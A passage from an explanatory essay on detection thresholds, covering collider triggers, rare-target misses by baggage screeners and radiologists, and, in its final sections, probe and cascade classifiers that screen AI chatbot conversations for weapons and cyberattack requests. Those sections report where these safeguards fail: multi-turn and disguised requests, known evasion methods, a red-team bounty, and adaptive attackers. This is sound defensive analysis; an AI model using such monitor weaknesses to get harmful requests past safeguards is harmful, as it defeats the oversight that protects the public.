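Prescaling is a form of sampling below the threshold, and the arithmetic applies to any monitoring system that can afford to check some of what it did not flag. Suppose the system missed m real events, and reviewers examine a random fraction f of the unflagged items. Each missed event has a chance f of being in the sample, so, as with repeated methane surveys, the chance of seeing at least one is

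1 − (1 − f)^m

Reviewers who check a fraction f of the events below the threshold find, on average, mf of the m missed events. Dividing the number they find by f therefore gives an estimate of m. The estimate's standard deviation, as a share of m, is √((1 − f)/(mf)). The table gives figures for f = 1%.

| Events missed | Expected number found | Chance of finding at least one | Standard deviation of the estimate |
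|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 315% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Practically 100% | 3% |

The sample gives an excellent estimate when there are 100,000 misses, but when there are only ten, the reviewers will probably find none and estimate zero. If they find one, they will estimate 100, so they can't get the right answer whatever the sample contains.

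A sample that contains no missed events still sets an upper limit on how many the system missed. If the system missed m events and the sample keeps a random fraction f of what it discarded, the chance of finding none is (1 − f)^m. For small f, this chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/f. If a 1% sample contains none, the reviewers can be fairly confident that the system missed no more than about 300 events. That limit might be reassuring if the events are spam messages, but it is hardly reassuring if each one is a disaster.

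Reviewing more items helps, but the workload soon becomes large. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of ten missed events, reviewers would have to examine 26% of all unflagged items, or about 260,000 out of a million. If there were only one missed event, they would have to examine 95%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every missed event they see. If they recognise only half, the effective share reviewed is half the actual share.

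The value of f depends heavily on which crossings are sampled. Recording 10 crossings a second at random from all 30 million would give an f of one in 3 million. The prescaled trigger in the example also records 10 a second, but only from the 10,000 with an H_T above 350 GeV, so its f for those is one in 1,000. It provides no information about crossings below 350 GeV, so it is a good choice only if physicists have reason to think that the misses lie not far below the threshold.

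### Scouting: more crossings, less about each

Finding a rare particle requires keeping nearly all of its decays, so CMS looked for another way to save bandwidth. The high-level trigger already has to reconstruct the jets and muons (heavier relatives of the electron) in a crossing to decide whether to select it. In scouting, CMS stores this reconstruction and discards the raw detector data, which shrinks the record from about a megabyte to about 10 kilobytes.

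In a busy period in 2018, the standard muon and jet streams recorded 1,000 crossings a second and took up 870 megabytes a second. The scouting streams recorded more than 7,000 crossings a second but used only 70 megabytes a second. By 2023 the average scouting rate had reached 17,000 crossings a second, ten times the standard rate. ATLAS has a similar stream, in which each record takes up 4.5 kilobytes instead of 1.5 megabytes.

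The extra room allows much lower thresholds.

| What the trigger looks for | Standard threshold (GeV) | Scouting threshold (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Total jet momentum, H_T | 1,050 | 280 |
| Two muons | 17 and 8 | 3 and 3 |
| One photon | 200 (110 for some isolated photons) | 30 |

Scouting let the CMS Collaboration search for lighter particles that decay into two jets. In the data used for the search, the standard trigger caught all such jet pairs only when their combined mass was above 1,250 GeV, compared with about 500 GeV for scouting. Physicists calculated the mass of the jet pair in each scouting record and plotted how often each mass occurred. Ordinary collisions give a smoothly falling curve, on which a new particle would appear as a bump. The physicists found no bump between 600 and 1,600 GeV, so they set upper limits of about 0.1 to 50 picobarns on how readily the collisions could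 produce such a particle, depending on its mass and the kind of jets. A process of one picobarn would have occurred about 130 times in the first scouting data, which CMS collected during the last days of the 2011 run. A related search that required a third jet reached down to 350 GeV.

Scouting also let CMS observe the η meson decaying into four muons for the first time. The η is a light particle, with a mass of about 0.55 GeV, and the muons from its decay usually have too little momentum for the standard trigger. The scouting data from 2017 and 2018 contained about 50 of these decays, on a background of 17. About five in a billion η mesons decay this way. With a prescale of 1,000, CMS would have had a 5% chance of recording even one of the 50.

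In the reduced record, the momentum of jets below 500 GeV is about 10% less precise, and nobody can return to the raw data to improve it. Anything the software left out is also lost. Until 2018, the software required each muon to leave a trace in at least two layers of the innermost detector, so CMS could not see muons from particles that had travelled more than about 11 cm before decaying. CMS later dropped the requirement and can now see decays out to about 100 cm, but only in data taken since the change.

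Scouting also can't recover what level 1 rejects. In 2016, level 1 passed crossings with an H_T above 200 GeV to one of the scouting streams, whose threshold was 250 GeV. As each crossing came to contain more collisions, CMS had to raise the level-1 threshold to 360 GeV. The stream's threshold stayed at 250 GeV, but most crossings between 250 and 360 GeV no longer reached the stream.

### Parking: full records for later

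After the trigger, CMS normally reconstructs its data in detail within about 48 hours, but its computers can keep up with only a few thousand crossings a second. In parking, CMS lowers the thresholds, writes the full raw data to tape, and reconstructs them when computers are free, for instance when the collider is off. Unlike scouting, parking keeps everything the detector recorded, but it requires a lot of storage. In 2018 CMS wrote about 2,000 megabytes of parked data a second, twice as much as its standard data.

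That year CMS used parking to study particles that contain a b quark, the second-heaviest quark. The beams weaken over the hours they circulate, so the trigger rate falls. CMS lowered the muon thresholds in steps as the rate fell, which kept level 1 near its limit throughout. It collected about 10 billion crossings with a pair of b quarks and reconstructed them in 2019.

The trigger responded to a muon from the decay of the particle containing one b quark, and CMS also recorded the particle containing the other b quark, however it decayed. These data therefore contained 10 billion decays that no trigger had selected, including kinds that CMS's triggers could not have picked out. Other CMS data from that period had at most 500 million such unbiased decays.

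Parked data are useful only if someone eventually processes them. In 2024, some backup data that CMS had parked in 2016 and 2017 had still not been processed.

### Measuring one trigger with another

Physicists need to know a trigger's recall, which they call its efficiency. They have to measure it using crossings that were recorded for reasons other than passing that trigger, because the trigger's own data contain only crossings that passed.

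To test its jet triggers, CMS used crossings that a muon trigger had recorded. Each contained a single muon well away from any jet, so the jets had played no part in the selection. For each level of jet momentum, the recall is

recall = crossings that both triggers selected / all crossings that the muon trigger selected

Plotting the fraction of jets that pass the trigger against their momentum gives a turn-on curve, the collider's version of the probability-of-detection curve for methane detectors. The curve rises gradually, rather than in a vertical step, because the trigger's quick measurement of momentum differs somewhat from the careful one physicists make later. As a result, some jets just above the threshold fail and some just below it pass.

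The scouting photon trigger has a threshold of 30 GeV. Its recall rises sharply around that value but exceeds 90% only above 45 GeV. In 2022, the scouting jet triggers required an H_T of 360 GeV and reached full recall at about 600 GeV, while the standard jet triggers required 1,050 GeV and reached it at about 1,300 GeV. Physicists often use only data above the point where recall levels off, so the range a search covers can begin well above the trigger's nominal threshold.

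A trigger with a looser threshold can also serve as the reference, even if it is prescaled. Physicists count how many of the crossings it recorded would have passed the stricter trigger. This works well for anything between the two thresholds but doesn't measure what lies below both.

With two independent detectors one can even estimate how many events both of them missed. If detector A finds a real events, detector B finds b, and c of these are the same, then A's recall is c/b and the total number of events is about

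a × b / c

Suppose detector A finds 400 events, detector B finds 100, and 80 are on both lists. A caught 80 of B's 100 events, so its recall is about 80% and the total is about 500. Together the two detectors found 420 different events, which leaves about 80 that neither found.

But if neither detector could register another 500 events, a, b and c would not change, and the estimate would still be 500 when the true number was 1,000. A fault in the level-1 electronics that stopped every trigger for an hour would also not change the recall that CMS measures with muons.

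### Triggers with no particular target

All the triggers so far look for something that a physicist specified in advance. CMS also runs two at level 1 that select whatever looks unusual. Each is based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. CMS trains them on crossings recorded at random, so they learn to handle ordinary collisions and do badly on strange ones. In the 2025 version of AXOL1TL, one of the two triggers, the anomaly score is the squared error of the reconstruction,

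Σ (x_i − x_i′)²

where x_i are the measured values and x_i′ the reconstructed ones, according to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. The trigger keeps a crossing if its score exceeds a threshold.

AXOL1TL works from a list of the muons, jets and energy totals that level 1 has already identified. The other trigger, CICADA, examines the pattern of energy deposits before they are sorted into particles. As a result, AXOL1TL does best with signals that form distinct jets or muons, and CICADA with large numbers of low-energy particles spread through the detector, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026).

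In 2024 the two triggers selected more than four billion crossings. The ones that no other trigger would have kept made up less than 1% of the level-1 rate. GELATO, the first ATLAS trigger of this kind, selected crossings at a much lower rate. Giacalone's review, for a conference in May 2026, gives the rate as one a second at level 1 and one every ten seconds after the high-level trigger, against targets of 500 and 10 a second. The LHC shut down in June 2026.

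The recall of such a trigger is hard to measure because nobody has specified which events it should find. CMS compares AXOL1TL with other triggers on simulated signals from a range of theories. At its chosen setting, the 2025 version caught a larger share of these signals than an H_T trigger did, while selecting fewer crossings overall. But the trigger is meant to catch signals that nobody has thought of yet, which these simulations don't include.

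CMS also looks for known particles among the crossings that AXOL1TL selected. Those with two muons show clear peaks for several, including the Z boson and the J/ψ. The Z boson, which is rarer and heavier, stands out more strongly. The network was not trained to recognise either particle. This is evidence that it tends to select rare physics over detector noise, though it might simply tend to select high-energy crossings.

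Physicists have tested related methods more thoroughly on data that CMS had already recorded. They planted signals of different strengths in simulated data and ran five anomaly searches for unusual jets. Vami reports that all five could find weaker signals than a general search for jet pairs, but none did as well as a search designed for that signal. A selection designed for jets with two cores was worse than no selection when the signal's jets had three. In another test, which used real data, they treated the top quark as unknown. The method picked out top quark jets without labels, and the features that made them unusual were the top quark's known mass, a b quark and three cores. The five searches found no convincing sign of a new particle in the data from 2016 to 2018.

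*DECADE* (2025) points out that existing anomaly triggers favour crossings with high momentum and lose the softer ones, so they have the same blind spot as an ordinary energy threshold. An ordinary collision with unusually energetic jets can easily get a higher anomaly score than a strange one at low energy. *DECADE* proposes a threshold that varies with momentum, so that the trigger keeps, for example, the strangest 0.1% of crossings at each level of momentum rather than the strangest 0.1% overall. If the total rate has to stay the same, each additional low-momentum crossing replaces a high-momentum one.

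## Baggage screening: people who look for what is almost never there

At an airport checkpoint, a screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides within a few seconds whether it shows a weapon. The screener's threshold is the amount of evidence they need to say yes. A collider trigger's threshold stays where physicists set it, but nobody sets a screener's threshold directly, and it tends to rise when weapons are rare.

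### How rarity raises the miss rate

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 volunteers to look for tools in artificial images that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays, made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. The volunteers reported whether they saw a tool and received feedback and points. Each person searched 200 images with a tool in half of them, 200 with a tool in 10%, and 2,000 with a tool in 1%, or only 20 images.

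People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. At the lowest frequency each person was shown only 20 tools, too few to measure one person's miss rate well, but the group was shown 240 and missed about 72. At a 7% miss rate, they would have missed 17. People also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people were giving up in less time than it takes on average to find a tool.

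How often each kind of target appears also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for forbidden items in bags. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of these, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items look like. Even so, a screener who reliably finds pocket knives may be much worse at finding an unusual bomb.

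### Trained screeners and doctors

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested new US security officers and found that these professionals also miss rare targets.

The most direct comparison comes from breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had expert readers examine the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% in clinical practice, where cancer was rare, but only 12% in a session where it was common. The difference can't be due to harder images, because the cancers were the same. However, a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of target frequency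 on radiologists' accuracy.

Baggage screeners have missed as many as 95% of targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That figure comes without a comparison at a higher target frequency, so it can't show how much rarity contributed to the misses.

### Seeing less well, or demanding more evidence

A person who misses more targets may have become worse at telling them from harmless objects, or may see them just as well but want more evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two numbers. It treats each image as giving the observer some amount of evidence, which varies at random around one average for harmless images and a higher average for images with a target. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint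 between the averages up to the observer's threshold. If H is the recall (psychologists call it the hit rate) and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. For example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.007) is −2.46.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, published averages that allow the calculation. Ten of their volunteers looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food, with these results:

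| Images with a tool | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

Recall fell by 21 percentage points, but d′ didn't change. People behaved like the technician who raises the threshold on a Geiger counter, which reduces both false alarms and recall without affecting the measurement. If they had seen less well and false alarms had stayed at 0.70%, d′ would have dropped to about 2.95. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages and the ten people made only about seven false alarms in one condition and six in the other.

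*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while d′ differed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. The shift was about as large for professionals as for novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The true average may therefore be lower than 1.8, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

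Raising the threshold is reasonable for someone who only wants to make as few errors as possible. If a share p of images contain a target, the best criterion for that purpose is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With d′ at 3.7, the formula gives a best criterion of 0 when half the images contain a target and 1.04 when 2% do. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers raised their criterion by 0.78, which is less than the formula gives. But the formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and at an airport they plainly aren't. If a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 2% would be 0 again. People seem to adjust to the frequency of targets without being told to, and the seriousness of a miss doesn't fully prevent this.

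The criterion shifts almost one standard deviation further when people learn after every image whether they were right, according to Caruso and colleagues. Most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing next time. A screener who lets a bag through rarely learns what was in it, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate the problem at checkpoints.

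### Threshold, early quitting or the wrong key

The two numbers don't show where in the process the bias arises. A person might look at the gun and decide it isn't one, stop searching before reaching it, or recognise it just after pressing the "no" key out of habit. Researchers have disagreed for about twenty years over how much each contributes.

Fleck and Mitroff argued that people missed rare tools because they pressed the wrong key. They gave ten other volunteers the same task with an extra key that reversed their answer to the previous image. Everyone saw 1,000 images with tools in 2% of them, 200 with tools in 10%, and 200 with tools in 50%.

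| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At the lowest frequency, people corrected nearly two thirds of their misses, although nobody had told them about them. Those without the key also slowed down by 161 milliseconds after a miss, as if they had noticed. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that frequency doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. This goes further than their data, because misses still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out an effect of that size.

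Wolfe's group replied in 2009 with a study, later included in the meta-analysis, in which people often missed some kinds of rare targets even though they could correct themselves. The disagreement may come from the pictures used. Fleck and Mitroff's objects lay separately on a white background, where people can easily recognise a tool a moment too late, but they may never notice one buried in clutter. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips matter much in radiology, where doctors spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

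If early quitting were the main cause of misses, making people take longer should help. In one experiment, Wolfe's group penalised fast answers with "speeding tickets", but misses remained common. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people might have avoided the penalty by waiting before they began to search. Another test put a target in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, but people didn't give their frequent "yes" answers any faster, according to an abstract by Wolfe and Van Wert that Schneier (2010) reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. This suggests that the threshold can move without people answering faster.

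The false alarms in Fleck and Mitroff's data also suggest that quitting is not the whole explanation. If the only change had been that people abandoned enough searches to reduce recall from 90% to 69%, false alarms should have fallen in about the same proportion, from 0.70% to 0.54%, but they fell to 0.06%.

Eye tracking shows that some people do miss targets because they never look at them. In one condition of an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 18% of the targets, and they looked at another 14% without reporting them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reports that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence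 effect* (2024) reports that, in displays that change while people watch, quitting early doesn't explain why they miss rare targets more often.

All three causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the images and the pace of work. Those proportions affect which remedies will help. An undo button corrects only slips, and making people search longer doesn't help if they look straight at the gun and still want more evidence before reporting it.

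### Projecting threats into real bags

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the picture is told at once that it was fictional. The share of these pictures that each screener reports measures their recall during live operation. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score is too low must take extra training.

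The score is less precise than it looks, because it varies by chance. A screener who truly catches 80% of projected threats and sees 100 in a month will score between about 72% and 88% in most months. The score also doesn't test the scanner, because the software adds the threat after the machine has scanned the bag, much as reactor technicians inject test signals after the detector. A scanner that shows real explosives poorly would therefore not lower anyone's score.

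The image library is another weakness. If it holds 1,000 images and a screener sees five per shift, the screener will have seen 1,000 projections after 200 shifts and may by then recognise some of the images. The library also contains only threats that somebody has thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that a screener would spot a new kind of weapon.

Projecting fake threats into X-ray images may improve detection as well as measure it, because it makes threats seem more common. If real threats almost never appear and the software adds a fake one to every hundredth bag, the apparent frequency rises from nearly zero to 1%. According to research that Becker and colleagues cite, detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with others. Outsiders can't examine this closely because the performance data are classified.

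Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. The researchers then added 50 planted images for every 150 ordinary ones. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted images and the other in 20%. Recall in the ordinary images rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted more often, and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller increase could be chance. In a version where all the planted images contained the same letter, recall for the other letter did not improve.

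This may be because people learned what to look for from the planted images. Eye tracking showed that their first dozen or so glances went mostly to shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter. A library full of handguns might therefore improve the detection of handguns but not explosives, while rising scores give the impression that screening in general has improved. It is unclear how far this carries over from letters to luggage, where people might learn a broader category such as "weapon". A quarter of all images in the experiment were also fictional, a larger share than any airport could use in practice.

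CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that projected images may not yet look real enough to change screeners' sense of how common threats are. Becker and colleagues found some benefit even when planted images looked exactly like ordinary ones and came with no feedback, so realism may matter more than feedback.

### Other remedies

In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. In that one, people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained one. They received feedback only during the bursts. Outside the bursts, they missed no larger a share of weapons than they did when weapons were common. The bursts added 40% to the workload, and false alarms rose, as one would expect if the bursts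 lowered the threshold.

Becker and colleagues also found that a burst of planted images helped about as much as spreading the same number through the task, but they saw no increase in false alarms. They took this as a sign that people had become better at finding the target, not just more willing to say yes. However, the letters they used were so easy to tell apart that false alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout, so a small shift in the threshold could have gone unnoticed.

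Researchers can also give people false feedback about their performance. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people so ready to report cancer that the usual low prevalence effect reversed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports the experiment. This would be hard to sustain in a real clinic, where doctors could check the feedback against their patients' records.

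The effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the object that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. Picking an object requires no threshold, and the object people picked was often the target. But someone still has to decide which bags to open. When other researchers added a second step, in which people judged whether the object they had picked was really a target, the effect returned.

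Hospitals often have two doctors read each mammogram. As with repeated methane surveys, the benefit depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, and each doctor misses 30% of cancers, the two together will miss only 9%.

*Errors in visual search* (2024) found that people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but miss more of the faint ones every time they look. A second reader should therefore be most useful for obvious targets. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second reader reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it didn't. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), planting extra cancers among the images did not increase detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

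### People who review automated alerts

Many reviewers see only what software has already flagged. The closest research is on computer-aided detection, in which a program marks suspicious spots on a medical image. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and cues from AI among the things that influence the effect of rarity, and cite a 2024 experiment in which more transparent computer-aided detection made people's decisions worse. The experiments described here all used images, so applying their results to people who read written alerts is an extrapolation.

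If the effect does carry over, the relevant frequency is the software's precision, the share of its alerts that are real. The detector for the computer service with ten malicious sessions in a million caught nine of them and raised about 1,009 alarms in total. Its reviewer would find something real in just under 1% of alerts, close to the lowest frequency that Wolfe and colleagues tested. A reviewer who missed 30% of the real alerts, the same rate as their volunteers, would reduce the recall of the whole system from 90% to 63%.

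Lowering the detector's threshold could then reduce the number of malicious sessions caught. Suppose the detector now flags all ten but produces ten times as many false alarms, so that only one alert in 1,000 is real. The reviewer has to catch at least 63% of the real ones to match the old result. If the extra false alarms raise the reviewer's threshold enough to reduce recall from 70% to 60%, the reviewer will catch six malicious sessions on average, slightly fewer than before, and have ten times as many alerts to read.

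## Classifiers that screen AI conversations for misuse

Companies that run AI chatbots also have to detect the very few users who ask for help making weapons or breaking into computers. The companies train their models to refuse, but some users get around this, so several companies also run classifiers that score each conversation and stop it when the score crosses a threshold. The classifiers have to decide while the user waits, so nobody can check an alarm before the conversation is stopped.

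Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them seek dangerous help. A false-alarm rate of 1% would interrupt about 10,000 harmless users a day, and a rate of 0.05% would still interrupt about 500. Some harmless users would be interrupted much more often than others. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble questions from people who defend computers against one.

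### How a probe turns activity into a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and the model computes its reply from them. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation x by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

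z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + b

The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and b = −2 give z = −0.9 and a score of 0.29. A real probe has thousands of weights. Engineers start with examples labelled harmful or harmless, and a computer adjusts the weights until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones score low. Kramár and colleagues used only 3,175 examples to train probes for Google's Gemini models.

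The probe has to combine the scores for a prompt's many tokens into one. An average can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt, as it hid the radiation hotspot among nine ordinary readings. Some of the Gemini test prompts were longer than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and a 100-token request makes up less than one part in 9,000 of such a prompt.

Taking the highest score of any single token has the opposite problem. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, and these chances were independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off an alarm 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they tested probes trained only on short prompts:

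| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 88% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 44% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 3% | 1.2% |

The last method works best because ten tokens are few enough for a short request to stand out, but one odd token can't trigger an alarm by itself. Training the second kind of probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

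### A language model as the classifier

A company can also have a second language model read the conversation and decide whether it is harmful, but this takes far more computation than a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because it uses activations that the model it protects has already computed.

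The extra cost doesn't buy better accuracy on every kind of prompt. This is how the ten-token probe compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that received written instructions for spotting cyberattack requests:

| Test prompts | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
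| Harmless long conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Misses** | | |
| Short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attack requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack requests that emerge over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests altered with known evasion methods | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another AI model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

To choose the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as heavily as ten points of missed attacks. For the service with 100 harmful conversations in a million, one point of false alarms means about 10,000 interrupted users, and ten points of misses means ten missed attacks. Under the same weighting, each missed attack would therefore count as much as 1,000 false alarms.

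The weighted error across all the tests was 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Flash, but the margins of error are wide. Neither seems accurate enough to use alone on a large service, where the probe, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, would interrupt about 7,000 harmless users a day.

### What a cascade gains and loses

In a cascade, the probe scores every conversation and sends only those above a first threshold to the language model. Let R₁ be the share of harmful conversations that the probe sends on, and R₂ the share of those that the language model flags. The recall of the whole system is

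R = R₁ × R₂

However good the language model is, R can't exceed R₁, because the language model never receives what the probe drops. If the probe sends on a share e of all conversations, and the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per conversation, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose the language model catches 90% of the harmful conversations it receives. If it read all one million conversations, it would also stop 500 harmless ones. The probe uses almost no compute, and its recall depends on the first threshold as follows.

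| Share sent on | Harmful conversations sent on | Harmful conversations stopped | Cost, compared with the language model reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 of 100 | 54 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 80 | 72 | 1% |
| 5% | 95 | about 86 | 5% |
| Everything | 100 | 90 | 100% |

If the probe worked alone, it would need a threshold like the one in the first row to keep false alarms below about 1,000 a day, and it would miss 40 of the 100 harmful conversations. In the cascade, a false alarm from the probe only leads to a second reading by the language model, so engineers can set the probe's threshold low enough to send on 5% of all conversations, most of them harmless. Only the language model can stop a conversation, so at most 500 harmless users are interrupted.

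The table assumes that the language model would also catch 90% of the conversations the probe drops. If it would have caught only one of the five dropped at the 5% setting, the cascade would stop 89 harmful conversations instead of 86. Shared misses therefore reduce the loss from a cascade, whereas they reduce the benefit of a system where any detector can raise an alarm.

### Google's probe with two thresholds

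Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds. The system treats a prompt below the lower one as harmless and a prompt above the upper one as an attack, and sends only the prompts in between to Flash. This saves money because Flash reviews fewer prompts, but if the probe scores a harmless prompt above the upper threshold, nothing corrects the mistake.

The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap. The paper also reports a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. A cascade can outperform the language model alone because the probe is sometimes right where the model is wrong, for instance on some long attack requests.

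The work informed probes Google has put into its public Gemini services. The tests covered only cyberattacks and only what users write, so they don't show whether a probe could stop a harmful reply partway through. The probe also missed over a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

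### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", which defines permitted and forbidden content. The reply classifier did not have the prompt as input, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only as an answer to that prompt. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that processes the prompt and reply together and checks the reply as the model writes it. The single classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute.

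Cunningham and colleagues then built a cascade of two language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If screening all traffic with the second model takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, about 77% of it in the first stage. Reducing the first stage's compute would therefore save the most.

They therefore replaced the first model with a probe that uses almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the language model. This cuts total compute to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was. For each conversation the probe sends on, the system adds 55% of the probe's z to 45% of the language model's equivalent and compares the sum with a second threshold. The combination did better than either classifier alone because their errors overlapped less than those of two language models. OpenAI has also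 used a first stage that needs little compute, but it checks only whether a conversation is about a risky topic such as biology.

The final version protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic tested it on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of all queries for refusal, which was about one in 110 of those the probe had sent on. Some of these flags may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

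To test recall, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious attack is one that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
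|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The large drop in compute follows from the arithmetic. The evidence that the last system is harder to defeat is much weaker, because it rests on one serious attack in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, testers would have found at most one serious attack about half the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025, although their own rebuilt version of that design had a rate of only 0.073%.

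No tester in the reward programme got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from either cascade. However, experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find methods that worked across the questions against the earlier cascade. Disguising a request can also make the answers worse. A Claude model's score on a difficult science exam fell from 74% to 32% with one such method and to 49% with another. The wide difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the quality of answers less.

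These attacks are planted signals, so they measure how hard the system is to defeat but not what share of real misuse it catches. To estimate that share, Anthropic would have to review a sample of the conversations that the probe let through. The tests also covered only the four kinds of weapon, so they don't show how well the system catches requests for help with fraud or a cyberattack.

### Requests that the model would have answered

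A classifier adds protection only when the model behind it would have answered. If the model answers a share q of harmful requests, and the classifier catches a share R of those, the share that gets through is

q × (1 − R)

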